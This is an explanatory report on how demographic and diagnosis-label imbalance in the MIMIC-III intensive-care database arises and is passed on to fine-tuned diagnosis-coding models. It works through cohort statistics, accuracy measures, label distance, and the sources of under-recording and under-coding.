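# Demographic label imbalance in MIMIC-III and its inheritance by fine-tuned diagnosis models

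## What MIMIC-III contains and how diagnosis models are trained on it

MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a de-identified database of critical-care admissions to one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2001 to 2012. The Laboratory for Computational Physiology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it from records the hospital collected during routine care. Researchers anywhere could apply to use it, and it became a standard source of training data for models that predict diagnoses.

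The labels these models learn from in MIMIC-III are uneven. Label imbalance can mean that some diagnoses are far more common than others, or that a single diagnosis is more common in one demographic group than in another. The groups also differ in size. White patients account for about 70% of the training notes in one popular benchmark (Shim, Lowet and colleagues, *An exploratory data analysis*, 2022). A model trained on these records may inherit the differences between groups, which means that it predicts a diagnosis more often for the group with the higher recorded rate (the share of the group's admissions that carry the diagnosis code). How far this happens depends partly on where the labels come from, what text the model receives, and which parts of the model the training changes.

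### One admission in 26 tables

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adult patients, aged 16 or over, with 49,785 hospital admissions. The database also covers 7,870 newborns admitted between 2001 and 2008. The paper's text gives 53,423 as the number of "distinct hospital admissions" for adults, but its table gives the same figure as the number of intensive-care stays. The table is almost certainly right, because the text also gives 49,785 admissions, and one admission can include several intensive-care stays.

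The adults in MIMIC-III are mostly old and very ill. Their median age is 65.8, and 11.5% of their admissions ended with a death in hospital. About 40% of admissions were to the medical intensive care unit, and the rest were to the coronary, cardiac surgery, general surgery and trauma units. Rates recorded in MIMIC-III therefore describe patients admitted to these five units and are a poor guide to rates in Boston's population.

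MIMIC-III stores its data in 26 tables linked by identifying numbers. Suppose a woman is hospitalised twice, a year apart. The PATIENTS table has one row for her, with a patient number. The ADMISSIONS table has two rows, one for each hospitalisation, with the same patient number but different admission numbers. Each stay in intensive care also has its own number. A researcher can use an admission number to look up her gender, ethnicity and type of insurance.

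Shim and colleagues calculated each patient's age from the date of birth and the time of admission. This works because the database's builders shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200, which preserved the intervals between them. The calculation fails for patients over 89, because privacy rules required the builders to obscure their true ages. These patients appear in the tables as more than 300 years old, so Shim and colleagues set their ages to 90.

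The same admission number links to her notes and her ICD-9 codes. The notes table holds nursing and physician notes, radiology reports and the discharge summary, which a clinician writes at the end of the stay. ICD-9 is the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and its codes are the standard billing codes for diagnoses and procedures. The diagnosis table has 651,047 rows, one for each code on each admission, or roughly eleven per admission. If the hospital billed for coronary atherosclerosis of a native artery, code 414.01, her row contains 41401 because the table omits the decimal point. A MIMIC dictionary table lists the title for each code.

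According to MIMIC's *The diagnoses_icd table*, the hospital generates diagnosis codes for billing at the end of each stay and ranks them by priority, and the ranking affects what the insurer pays. Documentation for MIMIC-IV, the successor database, says that trained staff determine the diagnoses by reading the signed clinical notes. The label on an admission is therefore a coder's interpretation, for billing purposes, of what a clinician wrote. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, estimated that the most frequent codes are under-coded by up to 35%.

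### The main training tasks

Most diagnosis models built on MIMIC-III assign medical codes to clinical text, much as a human coder does. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) defined the version of the task that later researchers adopted. The model takes a discharge summary, with any later addenda joined on and everything after 2,500 words cut off, and predicts yes or no for each code. The dataset, now known as MIMIC-III full, has 52,728 summaries and 8,921 codes, of which 6,918 are diagnoses and the rest procedures. The researchers used 47,724 summaries for training, 1,632 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 3,372 for testing. They split the data by patient, so nobody appears in both training and test. Training summaries have about 16 codes on average.

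Thousands of those codes are rare, and many researchers prefer a smaller version, MIMIC-III 50, which keeps only the 50 most frequent codes and the summaries that have at least one of them. Shim and colleagues counted 11,368 summaries in it: 8,066 for training, 1,573 for validation and 1,729 for testing. The set is so small because Mullenbach and colleagues cut the training portion to match the size used in an earlier study, so that the scores would be comparable. This also left the smallest ethnic groups with only two or three hundred training summaries each.

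In *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) trained models to recognise 25 conditions from measurements recorded over an intensive-care stay, without using the notes. They call this task phenotyping. Their benchmark suite uses data from 42,276 stays by 33,798 patients.

Researchers also train models to predict discharge diagnoses from admission notes, which contain only what was on record when the patient came in. The labels are still the codes assigned at the end of the stay. This is harder than coding a discharge summary, where the model often only has to find the phrase that names the diagnosis. An admission note may give little more than symptoms, history and a description of the patient, so the model may rely more on which diagnoses were common among similar patients in the training data. This makes the task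 more useful for studying how models inherit label imbalance.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the frozen encoder

A text-based diagnosis model has two parts, an encoder and a classifier. The encoder turns a note into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the note's content. The classifier turns the vector into a probability for each diagnosis code.

Developers rarely train the encoder from scratch. They start with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text, such as a hidden word or the next one, before receiving any diagnosis labels. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a general model further on large collections of biomedical or clinical text and then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of the target task, here notes paired with their codes.

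The arithmetic of learning from labels is much the same in old systems and new ones. In the network that Mullenbach and colleagues built, the probability for code $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^{\top} v_\ell + b_\ell)$$

where $v_\ell$ is the vector for the note, $\beta_\ell$ is a set of weights belonging to that code, $b_\ell$ is a constant offset, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then reduces the binary cross-entropy loss, a penalty summed over all the codes:

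$$L = -\sum_{\ell} \left[\, y_\ell \log \hat{y}_\ell + (1-y_\ell)\log(1-\hat{y}_\ell) \,\right]$$

Here $y_\ell$ is 1 if the coder assigned the code and 0 if not. When the code is present, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. After each batch of notes, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total loss. The formula uses whatever the coder entered as the target, so it treats a code that reflects billing habits the same as one that reflects disease.

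In full fine-tuning, these adjustments apply to both the encoder and the classifier. With a frozen encoder, developers keep the pretrained weights fixed and train only a new classifier, with parameters $\beta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. Comparing the two set-ups helps to identify the source of an association. If the encoder is frozen, any information its vectors contain about a patient's group was there before training on MIMIC-III labels began, though the classifier can still learn to use it.

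### Measures of accuracy

Researchers in this field report a handful of scores, and the choice among them can hide or expose an imbalance.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of true cases that the model finds | Ten admissions carry a code and the model flags seven of them: 0.70 |
| Precision | Share of the model's positive predictions that are correct | The model flags 14 admissions and seven carry the code: 0.50 |
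| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P+R) | Precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.70: 0.58 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random case with the diagnosis scores higher than a random case without it | Right order in 91 of 100 such pairs: 0.91 (guessing gives 0.50) |
| Micro-averaged F1 | One F1 for all decisions on all codes, pooled | A common code with 81 of 90 cases found and a rare code with 1 of 10, each with nine false alarms: 0.82 |
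| Macro-averaged F1 | F1 for each code separately, then the mean | The same two codes, scoring 0.90 and 0.10: 0.50 |
| Sample-averaged F1 | F1 for each admission separately, then the mean | All ten codes right for one patient, the only code wrong for another: 0.50 |

Frequent codes dominate micro-F1, so a model can score well on it while failing almost completely on rare diagnoses. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system that was perfect on the 500 most common codes in MIMIC-III full and ignored the other 8,400 or so would have a micro-F1 of 0.842 but a macro-F1 of only 0.052. Their own best model had a micro-F1 of 0.539 and a macro-F1 of 0.088.

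In the phenotyping benchmark, however, Harutyunyan and colleagues found no positive correlation between how common a condition was and how well their best model recognised it. Essential hypertension, the most common of the 25 conditions, had the lowest AUROC, at 0.68, and acute cerebrovascular disease (stroke and related conditions) had the highest, at 0.91. Chronic conditions were generally harder to recognise than acute ones.

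The sample average is useful for comparing demographic groups because it gives every admission its own score. A researcher can average the scores within each group and test whether two groups differ, which is why Shim and colleagues added it to the usual micro and macro figures. AUROC needs more care because, when calculated within a group, it measures only whether the model ranks that group's patients correctly against one another. Two groups can have the same AUROC while a single cut-off for flagging a diagnosis finds a much larger share of the true cases in one than in the other.

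### Use in 2025 and 2026

A newer database, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III and covers 2008 to 2019. Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues (2026) report in *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* that it includes almost 300,000 patients and more than 430,000 admissions, of which about 73,000 were intensive care stays. Because the two databases overlap in place and time, finding the same result in both is weaker confirmation than finding it at two different hospitals.

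Until recently, researchers used MIMIC-III much more than its successor, MIMIC-IV. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, reviewed 1,307 clinical studies published up to August 2022 and found that 905 used MIMIC-III and 197 used MIMIC-IV. Use of MIMIC-IV then grew quickly. Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, found 1,150 articles on it from 2021 to 2024. Neither count extends to 2025, so the evidence for the last two years comes from individual papers.

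Those papers suggest that MIMIC-III is now used mainly as a benchmark, and is still used often. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) treats both databases as standard benchmarks, and Mantovani and colleagues trained on both. *CoLa-ICD* (2026) includes MIMIC-III 50 to allow comparison with earlier work, and reports a micro-F1 of 0.741, compared with 0.614 for the 2018 model of Mullenbach and colleagues. Progress on rare codes has been slower. In *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), a small language model that writes out its predictions instead of answering yes or no for each code reached a macro-F1 of about 7% on the full MIMIC-III code set. That experiment used a newer split of the data, with 52,723 summaries and 8,929 codes, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those from the 2018 split.

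### Access and the data use agreement

PhysioNet, an online repository for medical research data, distributes the database only to credentialed users who have completed a course on research with human data and signed a data use agreement (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). They agree not to try to identify any person or institution in the records, to keep the data secure, to give nobody else access, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. Those who publish their results openly must also contribute their code to an open repository.

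Language models have made the ban on sharing records harder to follow. *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), a PhysioNet notice, counts sending records to an outside company's model as prohibited sharing and strongly recommends running models on the researcher's own machines. It allows cloud services only if the researcher can verify that the company does not keep the data, train on it or let employees read it.

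In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet asks researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information, and to share it only through PhysioNet under the original agreement. Outsiders therefore usually need the same credentials as the people who trained a model to check it for differences between demographic groups. Some cannot get them, because PhysioNet has blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain controlled-access datasets since July 2025, under the policy in *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025). More than half of the studies that Kallout and colleagues reviewed had a corresponding author in China.

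## Group sizes and diagnosis frequencies in MIMIC-III

Most patients in MIMIC-III are White and over 50, and more than half have Medicare, the US government insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with serious illnesses. Shim and colleagues counted how many of the 8,066 training summaries in MIMIC-III 50 came from each group.

| Characteristic | Number of summaries and share of the total |
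|---|---|
| Gender | Men 4,473 (55.5%), women 3,593 (44.5%) |
| Age | 0–17: 440 (5.5%), 18–29: 300 (3.7%), 30–49: 1,148 (14.2%), 50–69: 2,931 (36.3%), 70–89: 2,817 (34.9%), 90 and over: 430 (5.3%) |
| Ethnicity | White 5,651 (70.1%), Black 799 (9.9%), Hispanic 311 (3.9%), Asian 208 (2.6%), other 1,097 (13.6%) |
| Insurance | Medicare 4,440 (55.0%), private 2,636 (32.7%), Medicaid 709 (8.8%), other 281 (3.5%) |

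The "Other" ethnicity group includes everyone whose ethnicity the hospital did not record. The group aged 0 to 17 must consist almost entirely of newborns, because MIMIC-III has no patients between infancy and age 16.

The shares also depend on whether a researcher counts patients or stays. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, rebuilt the cohort that Harutyunyan and colleagues had used to predict deaths in hospital. Black patients made up 8.2% of the cohort but had 9.5% of the intensive-care stays, because they came back more often (1.36 stays each, against 1.17 for White patients). Models are trained on stays and notes, so the share of stays is more relevant to training than the share of patients.

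Groups defined by more than one characteristic can be very small. After combining repeat records of the same patient and diagnosis, *See Me, Believe Me* (2024) had 6,076 records for older White women and 81 for older Latina women.

MIMIC-III reflects the patient mix of one hospital. Röösli and colleagues built a matching cohort from STARR, Stanford's database of patient records. In that cohort, White patients accounted for only 52.5% of stays, Hispanic patients for 15.8%, and Asian patients for 13.8%.

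### Why some studies report 81% White

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) also used the benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues, but they report a mortality cohort that is 80.9% White, compared with 71.2% in Röösli and colleagues. Their larger cohort for predicting diagnoses, with 30,598 records, is 81.0% White.

Part of the difference may come from selection. Zhang and colleagues required nursing or physician notes from the first 48 hours, which left 15,892 records for the mortality task, while Röösli and colleagues had about 21,000 stays. The main reason is probably how the two teams handled patients of unknown ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues dropped them when comparing ethnic groups, and may have done the same when calculating the 81%, while Röösli and colleagues kept them under "Other".

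Other cohorts support this explanation. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), a study of 23,426 adults, and *MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of synthetic patient records, both list missing ethnicity separately. *AutoScore*, which describes a tool for building clinical risk scores, combines other and unknown into one category in its cohort of 44,918 intensive-care episodes. All three cohorts are about 71% White when these categories are included. Recalculating from the published counts without them gives between 81% and 84%.

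| Cohort | White, everyone included | Category removed | White, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim and colleagues | 70.1% | Other and unknown (13.6%) | 81.1% |
| *AutoScore* | 71.0% | Other and unknown (13.3%) | 81.9% |
| Röösli and colleagues | 71.2% | Other and unknown (13.8%) | 82.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | 70.9% | Missing only (14.7%) | 83.1% |
| Salarian and colleagues | 71.2% | Unknown only (15.2%) | 84.0% |

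The figures 70% and 81% can describe the same patients. Patients recorded as White account for 70% of all training examples, while 81% is closer to the White share among patients whose ethnicity is known. If ethnicity were missing at random, 81% would be the better estimate of the White share of all patients.

Ethnicity is probably not missing at random in MIMIC-III. In the cohort of Shi and colleagues, it was missing for 19.2% of the patients who died in the first five days of intensive care and 14.6% of the rest. Röösli and colleagues found a death rate of 18.7% in their "Other" group, compared with 12.9% among White patients. Perhaps staff have less chance to ask patients who arrive unconscious or die quickly. Dropping these records, as *See Me, Believe Me* does, removes a disproportionate number of very sick patients. Race data are also incomplete in MIMIC-IV. *Potential source of bias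 in AI models* describes a sepsis cohort in which 68.8% of patients were White and 14.6% had no specified race.

### Common diagnoses and the long tail

Diagnosis codes are even more uneven than demographic groups. Summaries in MIMIC-III full have about 16 codes on average, and Shim and colleagues found that those in MIMIC-III 50 average 5.7, drawn from only 50 codes. So roughly a third of all code assignments come from about half a percent of the code list. The rest are spread over almost 8,900 codes, many of which have only a handful of cases. Even among the 50 most common codes, frequency drops steeply after the first few.

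With 5.7 codes per summary, the average code in MIMIC-III 50 has about 920 training cases. Shim and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in the number of codes per summary by ethnicity. If the number were the same for every group, about 640 of the 920 cases would come from White patients and 24 from Asian patients. The Asian total would be even lower for the less frequent codes in the set.

When Johnson and colleagues grouped adult stays by primary code (the one listed first), diseases of the circulatory system were the largest category, at 36.6%, followed by diseases of the digestive system at 10.4%. The most frequent single primary code was coronary atherosclerosis of a native artery, at 7.1% of adult admissions, followed by unspecified septicaemia at 4.2% and one type of heart attack at 3.6%.

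The circulatory share is smaller when researchers count every code on the record. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2021) puts it at 22% of all diagnosis entries, including those of newborns. Circulatory disease was still the most common category by a wide margin. Among the 25 diagnosis groups that Zhang and colleagues used, the four most common were essential hypertension (41.1% of records), coronary atherosclerosis and other heart disease (32.7%), cardiac dysrhythmias (31.6%) and congestive heart failure (27.7%).

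### Care units and gender

The specialties a hospital offers affect which diagnoses appear in its records, and in MIMIC-III they also affect how those diagnoses are split between men and women. These are Johnson and colleagues' figures for adults, grouped by the first intensive-care unit of each admission.

| Unit | Admissions | Men | Circulatory disease as primary code | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
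| Medical | 19,770 | 51.6% | 13.6% | 64.9 |
| Cardiac surgery recovery | 9,156 | 65.5% | 78.6% | 67.6 |
| Surgical | 8,110 | 52.4% | 29.5% | 63.6 |
| Coronary | 7,258 | 57.9% | 71.4% | 70.1 |
| Trauma surgical | 5,491 | 60.7% | 12.6% | 59.9 |

Cardiac surgery recovery has the highest share of men and the highest share of circulatory disease of any unit. If men and women within each unit were equally likely to have a circulatory disease as their primary diagnosis, the rate across the whole hospital would still be 38.5% for men and 33.8% for women, because a larger share of the men are in the two cardiac units. Without the cardiac surgery patients, the gap would shrink from 4.7 percentage points to 1.3.

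The gap is real, since patients are in that unit because they have heart disease, but its size depends on how many heart operations the hospital performs. A model trained on data from a hospital without cardiac surgery would learn from a weaker link between being male and having circulatory disease. The trauma unit has a similar effect. An injury is the primary diagnosis in 51.7% of its stays, and three in five of its patients are men.

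For individual diagnoses, the best gender figures come from the 30,598 records of Zhang and colleagues. Their table has its "male" and "female" headings the wrong way round. Men are 56% of the cohort, and only with the headings reversed do the two columns average out to the overall rates in the same table. The corrected recorded rates are:

| Diagnosis group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary atherosclerosis and other heart disease | 38.0% | 25.8% |
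| Disorders of lipid metabolism | 27.6% | 23.7% |
| Acute myocardial infarction | 12.2% | 10.5% |
| Diabetes without complication | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| Essential hypertension | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| Respiratory failure | 16.2% | 19.2% |
| Congestive heart failure | 25.8% | 30.2% |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 21.5% | 26.5% |

Coronary atherosclerosis has by far the largest gap, with the higher rate in men. Women have the higher rate of congestive heart failure, so the pattern does not extend to heart disease in general. Men do not have more illness overall either, since 92.3% of their records and 93.2% of women's have at least one of the 25 diagnoses.

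### Small groups and low recorded rates

A group may supply few training cases of a diagnosis because the group is small or because its recorded rate is low:

$$\text{cases} = \text{admissions in the group} \times \text{recorded rate}$$

Researchers using MIMIC-III sometimes confuse a group's share of the patients with a diagnosis with the rate of that diagnosis within the group. Zhang and colleagues found that 55.8% of the patients whose discharge notes contained terms related to hypertension were men, and they contrast this with the US population, in which hypertension is about equally common in men and women. But about 56% of the adult patients in MIMIC-III are men, so 55.8% is almost exactly what equal rates would produce. In the diagnosis codes, women have a slightly higher rate of hypertension than men.

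The same comparison does show a difference for HIV, where 64.6% of the patients were men, and for mental illness, where 48.4% were. Because women are only 44% of all patients, the second figure means that their rate of mental illness is about a third higher than men's. Sogancioglu and colleagues report the opposite, that men received mental disorder diagnoses more often. This is probably because their category included drug-related disorders, which were common among the men, while Zhang and colleagues counted addiction separately.

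In the cohort of Zhang and colleagues, women are a large group with a low recorded rate of coronary atherosclerosis. They have 44% of the records but only 35% of the cases, about 3,470 against 6,520 for men. Asian patients in MIMIC-III 50 are a small group, so they would have few cases even of a diagnosis recorded at the same rate in every ethnic group. If that rate were 30%, the training set would contain about 1,700 White cases and 62 Asian ones. A model would have few examples of how the disease appears in Asian patients, but the disease would not look less common among them in the labels. Collecting more records would add Asian cases but would not change the low recorded rate in women.

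In very small groups, the recorded rate of a diagnosis is a poor estimate of its true rate. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) studied 48,745 admission notes and found only seven mentions of transgender patients in the training portion. If a diagnosis had a true rate of 10%, there would be a 48% chance of seeing no cases among seven people (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Most diagnoses appear less often in this group than in the others, but with so few patients, we can infer almost nothing about their health from this difference.

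### Ethnicity, age and insurance

Within broad disease categories, each ethnic group's share of the diagnoses is mostly close to its share of the patients. Sogancioglu and colleagues found that White patients accounted for about 70% of the diagnoses in most categories, which is also their share of patients. Asian and Hispanic patients were each 4% of the patients and had around 5% of the diagnoses. Black patients were 8% of the patients but had between 10% and 15% of the diagnoses. Some of that excess must come from repeat admissions, since every admission adds a set of codes.

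Narrower diagnoses vary more between patient groups. Van Aken and colleagues compared the most common diagnoses across White, African American, Hispanic and Asian patients and found large differences in how often each was recorded. They also found clear patterns by age, with acute kidney failure more common in older patients and drug abuse in younger ones. Shim and colleagues found much clearer differences between age groups than between ethnic groups. Older patients had more codes per summary, and the codes of patients under 30 were concentrated on a smaller set of diagnoses.

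These age differences complicate any comparison by ethnicity. In MIMIC-III 50, Medicare covers 57.7% of White patients and 38.9% of Hispanic patients. Since most people qualify for Medicare by turning 65, the Hispanic patients are probably younger on average. Some of the difference in the two groups' diagnoses would then come from age, and would remain even if ethnicity were unrelated to disease and coding.

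A diagnosis may be more common among Medicare patients because they are older, not because of how they pay. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, is a better sign of poverty, but its coverage also differs between ethnic groups. It covers 26.4% of Hispanic patients. Shim and colleagues give the White figure as 0.63%, which is probably a slip for 6.3%, because at 0.63% the Black, Asian and other patients together would need a Medicaid rate of 28% to reach the total of 709, which is higher than the Hispanic rate.

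Gender is another, smaller complication. Sogancioglu and colleagues report that about 55% of the Black patients in MIMIC-III are women, compared with 44% of all patients. Given the diagnosis rates by gender above, this difference alone would lower the recorded rate of coronary atherosclerosis among Black patients by a little over one percentage point.

Comparing patients of the same age, gender and insurance could solve this, but MIMIC-III 50 is too small for many such comparisons. If Hispanic patients had the same age profile as everyone else, only about 12 of their 311 training summaries would come from people aged 18 to 29. The full dataset has about six times as many training summaries, which helps with common diagnoses but much less with rare ones.

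### Label distance

Shim and colleagues proposed a single number to describe how unusual a group's diagnoses are. They call it label distance, and they found that their coding model was less accurate for groups with a higher one. For a group $k$ with $N_k$ summaries, it is

$$D_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i=1}^{N_k} \left( 1 - \frac{u \cdot v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert} \right)$$

The vector $v_i$ has 50 entries for one summary, 1 for each code the patient has and 0 for the others. The vector $u$ is the average of these vectors over the whole dataset, so each entry is the overall recorded rate of one code. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they share no nonzero entries. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance for each summary, and $D_k$ is the average of these distances over the group.

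Suppose there are four codes with overall rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so that $u = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, which has a length of 0.548. A patient with only the first code has the vector $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, a similarity of 0.4 / 0.548 = 0.73 and a distance of 0.27. A patient with only the rarest code is much further away, at 0.82. A patient with the first two codes has a similarity of 0.7 / (0.548 × 1.414) = 0.90 and a distance of 0.10.

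In MIMIC-III 50, the values were:

| Characteristic | Label distance |
|---|---|
| Gender | Women 0.613, men 0.615 |
| Age | 0–17: 0.737, 18–29: 0.746, 30–49: 0.684, 50–69: 0.610, 70–89: 0.564, 90 and over: 0.560 |
| Ethnicity | Other 0.607, White 0.610, Asian 0.626, Black 0.633, Hispanic 0.646 |
| Insurance | Medicare 0.579, private 0.653, Medicaid 0.658, other 0.691 |

Age makes the most difference, with a range of 0.186. The range for ethnicity is 0.039, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.14 among patients within each group. With only 208 Asian summaries, the gap of 0.016 between Asian and White patients could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps for Black and Hispanic patients.

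Some of the gap between Hispanic and White patients comes from the difference in insurance, and so probably from age. The average distance is 0.579 for patients with Medicare and 0.657 for everyone else. If White and Hispanic patients differed only in how many have Medicare, their average distances would be 0.612 and 0.627, a gap of 0.015, which is about two fifths of the actual 0.036. Medicare status is a crude proxy for age, so adjusting for age directly might explain more of the gap.

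Label distance is a limited measure of label imbalance because two groups can be equally far from the average in different directions, and so have similar values but different diagnoses. For example, men and women have practically the same label distance, even though their recorded rates of coronary atherosclerosis differ by 12 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' data.

The number of codes a patient has also affects the result. In the four-code example, the patient with only the most common diagnosis is almost three times as far from the average as the patient with the two most common, although neither is unusual. The effect is just as strong with 50 codes. If all 50 were equally common, the distance for a patient with $n$ codes would be $1 - \sqrt{n/50}$, whichever codes they were. That is 0.76 for three codes and 0.55 for ten, about the same as the range between the youngest adults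 and the oldest patients in MIMIC-III 50.

These figures are only a guide to the size of the effect, because the real codes are not equally common. But as age increases, the number of codes per summary rises and label distance falls, as it would if the number of codes were the main cause. The high label distance for patients aged 18 to 29 therefore partly reflects how few codes they have, as well as how unusual those codes are. Comparing patients with the same number of codes would separate the two effects.

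## Why recorded diagnosis rates can differ from true disease rates

A group can have a low recorded rate of a disease for four reasons. The disease may be less common in the group. People in the group who have it may be less likely to reach this hospital's intensive care. Clinicians may miss the diagnosis or make it late. Or the hospital's coders may leave the diagnosis off the bill even though clinicians wrote it in the notes.

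Apart from codes that coders enter by mistake, the recorded rate for group $g$ is

$$r_g = p_g \times m_g \times c_g$$

where $p_g$ is the share of the group's admissions in which the patient has the disease, $m_g$ is the share of those cases that clinicians diagnose and write down, and $c_g$ is the share of the written diagnoses that coders enter. Prevalence and selection together determine the first term:

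$$p_g = \frac{q_g\, a_g}{q_g\, a_g + (1-q_g)\, b_g}$$

Here $q_g$ is the fraction of the group's population that has the disease, $a_g$ is the chance that a person with the disease enters intensive care at this hospital, and $b_g$ is the corresponding chance for a person without it.

Suppose that 10% of the people in group A have a disease. In a year, 4 in every 1,000 of them enter intensive care, and so does 1 in every 1,000 of the others. The disease is then present in 31% of the group's admissions. If clinicians diagnose 80% of these cases and coders enter 90% of the diagnoses, the recorded rate is 22%. Group B has a recorded rate of 17%, and any one of these differences would be enough to explain it:

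| Possible difference | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the population who have the disease | 10% | 7% |
| Intensive-care admissions per 1,000 people with the disease | 4 | 2.7 |
| Cases that clinicians diagnose | 80% | 60% |
| Written diagnoses that coders enter | 90% | 67.5% |

In MIMIC-III's diagnosis table, all four versions of group B would look the same.

### Prevalence and selection

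Some diseases really are more common in some groups. *Transport-based transfer learning on Electronic Health Records* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, a lung and liver disorder that is more common in people of Northern European descent, so a higher recorded rate among White patients in MIMIC-III would not be surprising. The paper also compares the diagnosis codes of MIMIC-III patients with different types of insurance and finds significant differences between some groups. That comparison cannot show how much of the difference reflects true prevalence, because insurance also affects who gets care and when.

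Selection can raise or lower a recorded rate even when every diagnosis is recorded correctly. Heart surgery at this hospital, for example, raises the recorded rate of circulatory disease among men. A group's recorded rate of one disease also falls if its members often come in for something else. Most trauma patients are men, and every injured man without heart failure lowers the recorded rate of heart failure among men. This may be one reason women have a higher recorded rate of heart failure than men.

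### Missed and delayed diagnoses

To count missed diagnoses, researchers need a test that everyone took, whether or not their doctors suspected disease. MIMIC-III has no such test, but UK Biobank, a large British health study, took blood from every participant at enrolment. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the blood test results with the medical records of 186,449 participants, counting a condition as recorded if the records contained a diagnosis or a relevant treatment.

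| Blood result in the range for | No record at enrolment | Of these, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% |

These figures overstate the number of missed diagnoses, because one abnormal result does not establish a diagnosis. Among participants without a recorded diagnosis who were retested a few years later, only 26% of those who first had anaemia-range results were still in that range.

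Among participants with anaemia-range results, 57% of those who were non-white already had a record of anaemia at enrolment, compared with 36% of those who were white. If anaemia were equally common in both groups, its recorded rate would be about 1.6 times as high in the non-white group. Severity did not explain the later differences in recording, and inherited blood disorders explained only a small part. For diabetes, recording did not differ significantly by ethnicity before adjustment for other characteristics, but after adjustment it was slower in non-white participants. Under-recording can therefore exaggerate a group's rate of one disease relative to other groups and understate its rate of another.

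British general practice is a poor guide to intensive care in Boston, where patients have far more tests. MIMIC-III has an average of 380 laboratory measurements per adult admission. But tests can be less accurate in some groups. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, can give a reassuring reading when the true level is dangerously low. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, a study of 87,971 patients in five databases, found that the oximeter's accuracy differed between Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients. It cites earlier work by Sjoding and colleagues, in which low oxygen that the oximeter missed was almost three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. Staff who don't notice the low oxygen have no reason to record a diagnosis.

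### Under-coding in MIMIC-III

Coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis from a test result if no clinician has written the diagnosis down. Under-coding is a separate problem, in which the notes contain the diagnosis but the code is missing.

Searle and colleagues looked for such cases in the "discharge diagnosis" section, a short list that appears in 92% of MIMIC-III's discharge summaries. They used MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text and links them to standard codes, and limited it to the 400 most frequent ICD-9 codes. After correcting the program with 864 manual annotations, they ran it on every list and compared its output with the hospital's codes. A qualified coder and a doctoral student then checked samples. They judged the program's codes correct 96% of the time when the hospital had assigned the same code and 88% of the time when it had not. The researchers call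 the result a silver standard because people checked only part of it.

Estimated under-coding ranges from 0% to 35% across the ten most frequent codes. Unspecified hypertension, the most frequent code, had 3,312 potentially missing cases, equal to 16% of the roughly 20,700 cases the hospital did code. The hospital may therefore have missed about 14% of all cases, coded and uncoded.

The true figures could be higher, because the program read only the diagnosis list and could not find conditions mentioned elsewhere in the summary, or lower, because about one in eight of its extra codes was wrong. Some codes may also look missing because the coder chose a more specific one, as Searle and colleagues suspect happened with septicaemia.

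Professional coders have also re-coded samples of MIMIC-III. For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), coders coded 302 hospital charts from scratch and then checked any original codes they had not used. They confirmed 2,370 of the 5,250 original codes (45%) and added 1,044 new ones, about 3.5 per chart. If the new coders were always right, the hospital's coders missed 31% of the codes they should have entered, and more than half of the codes they entered were unsupported.

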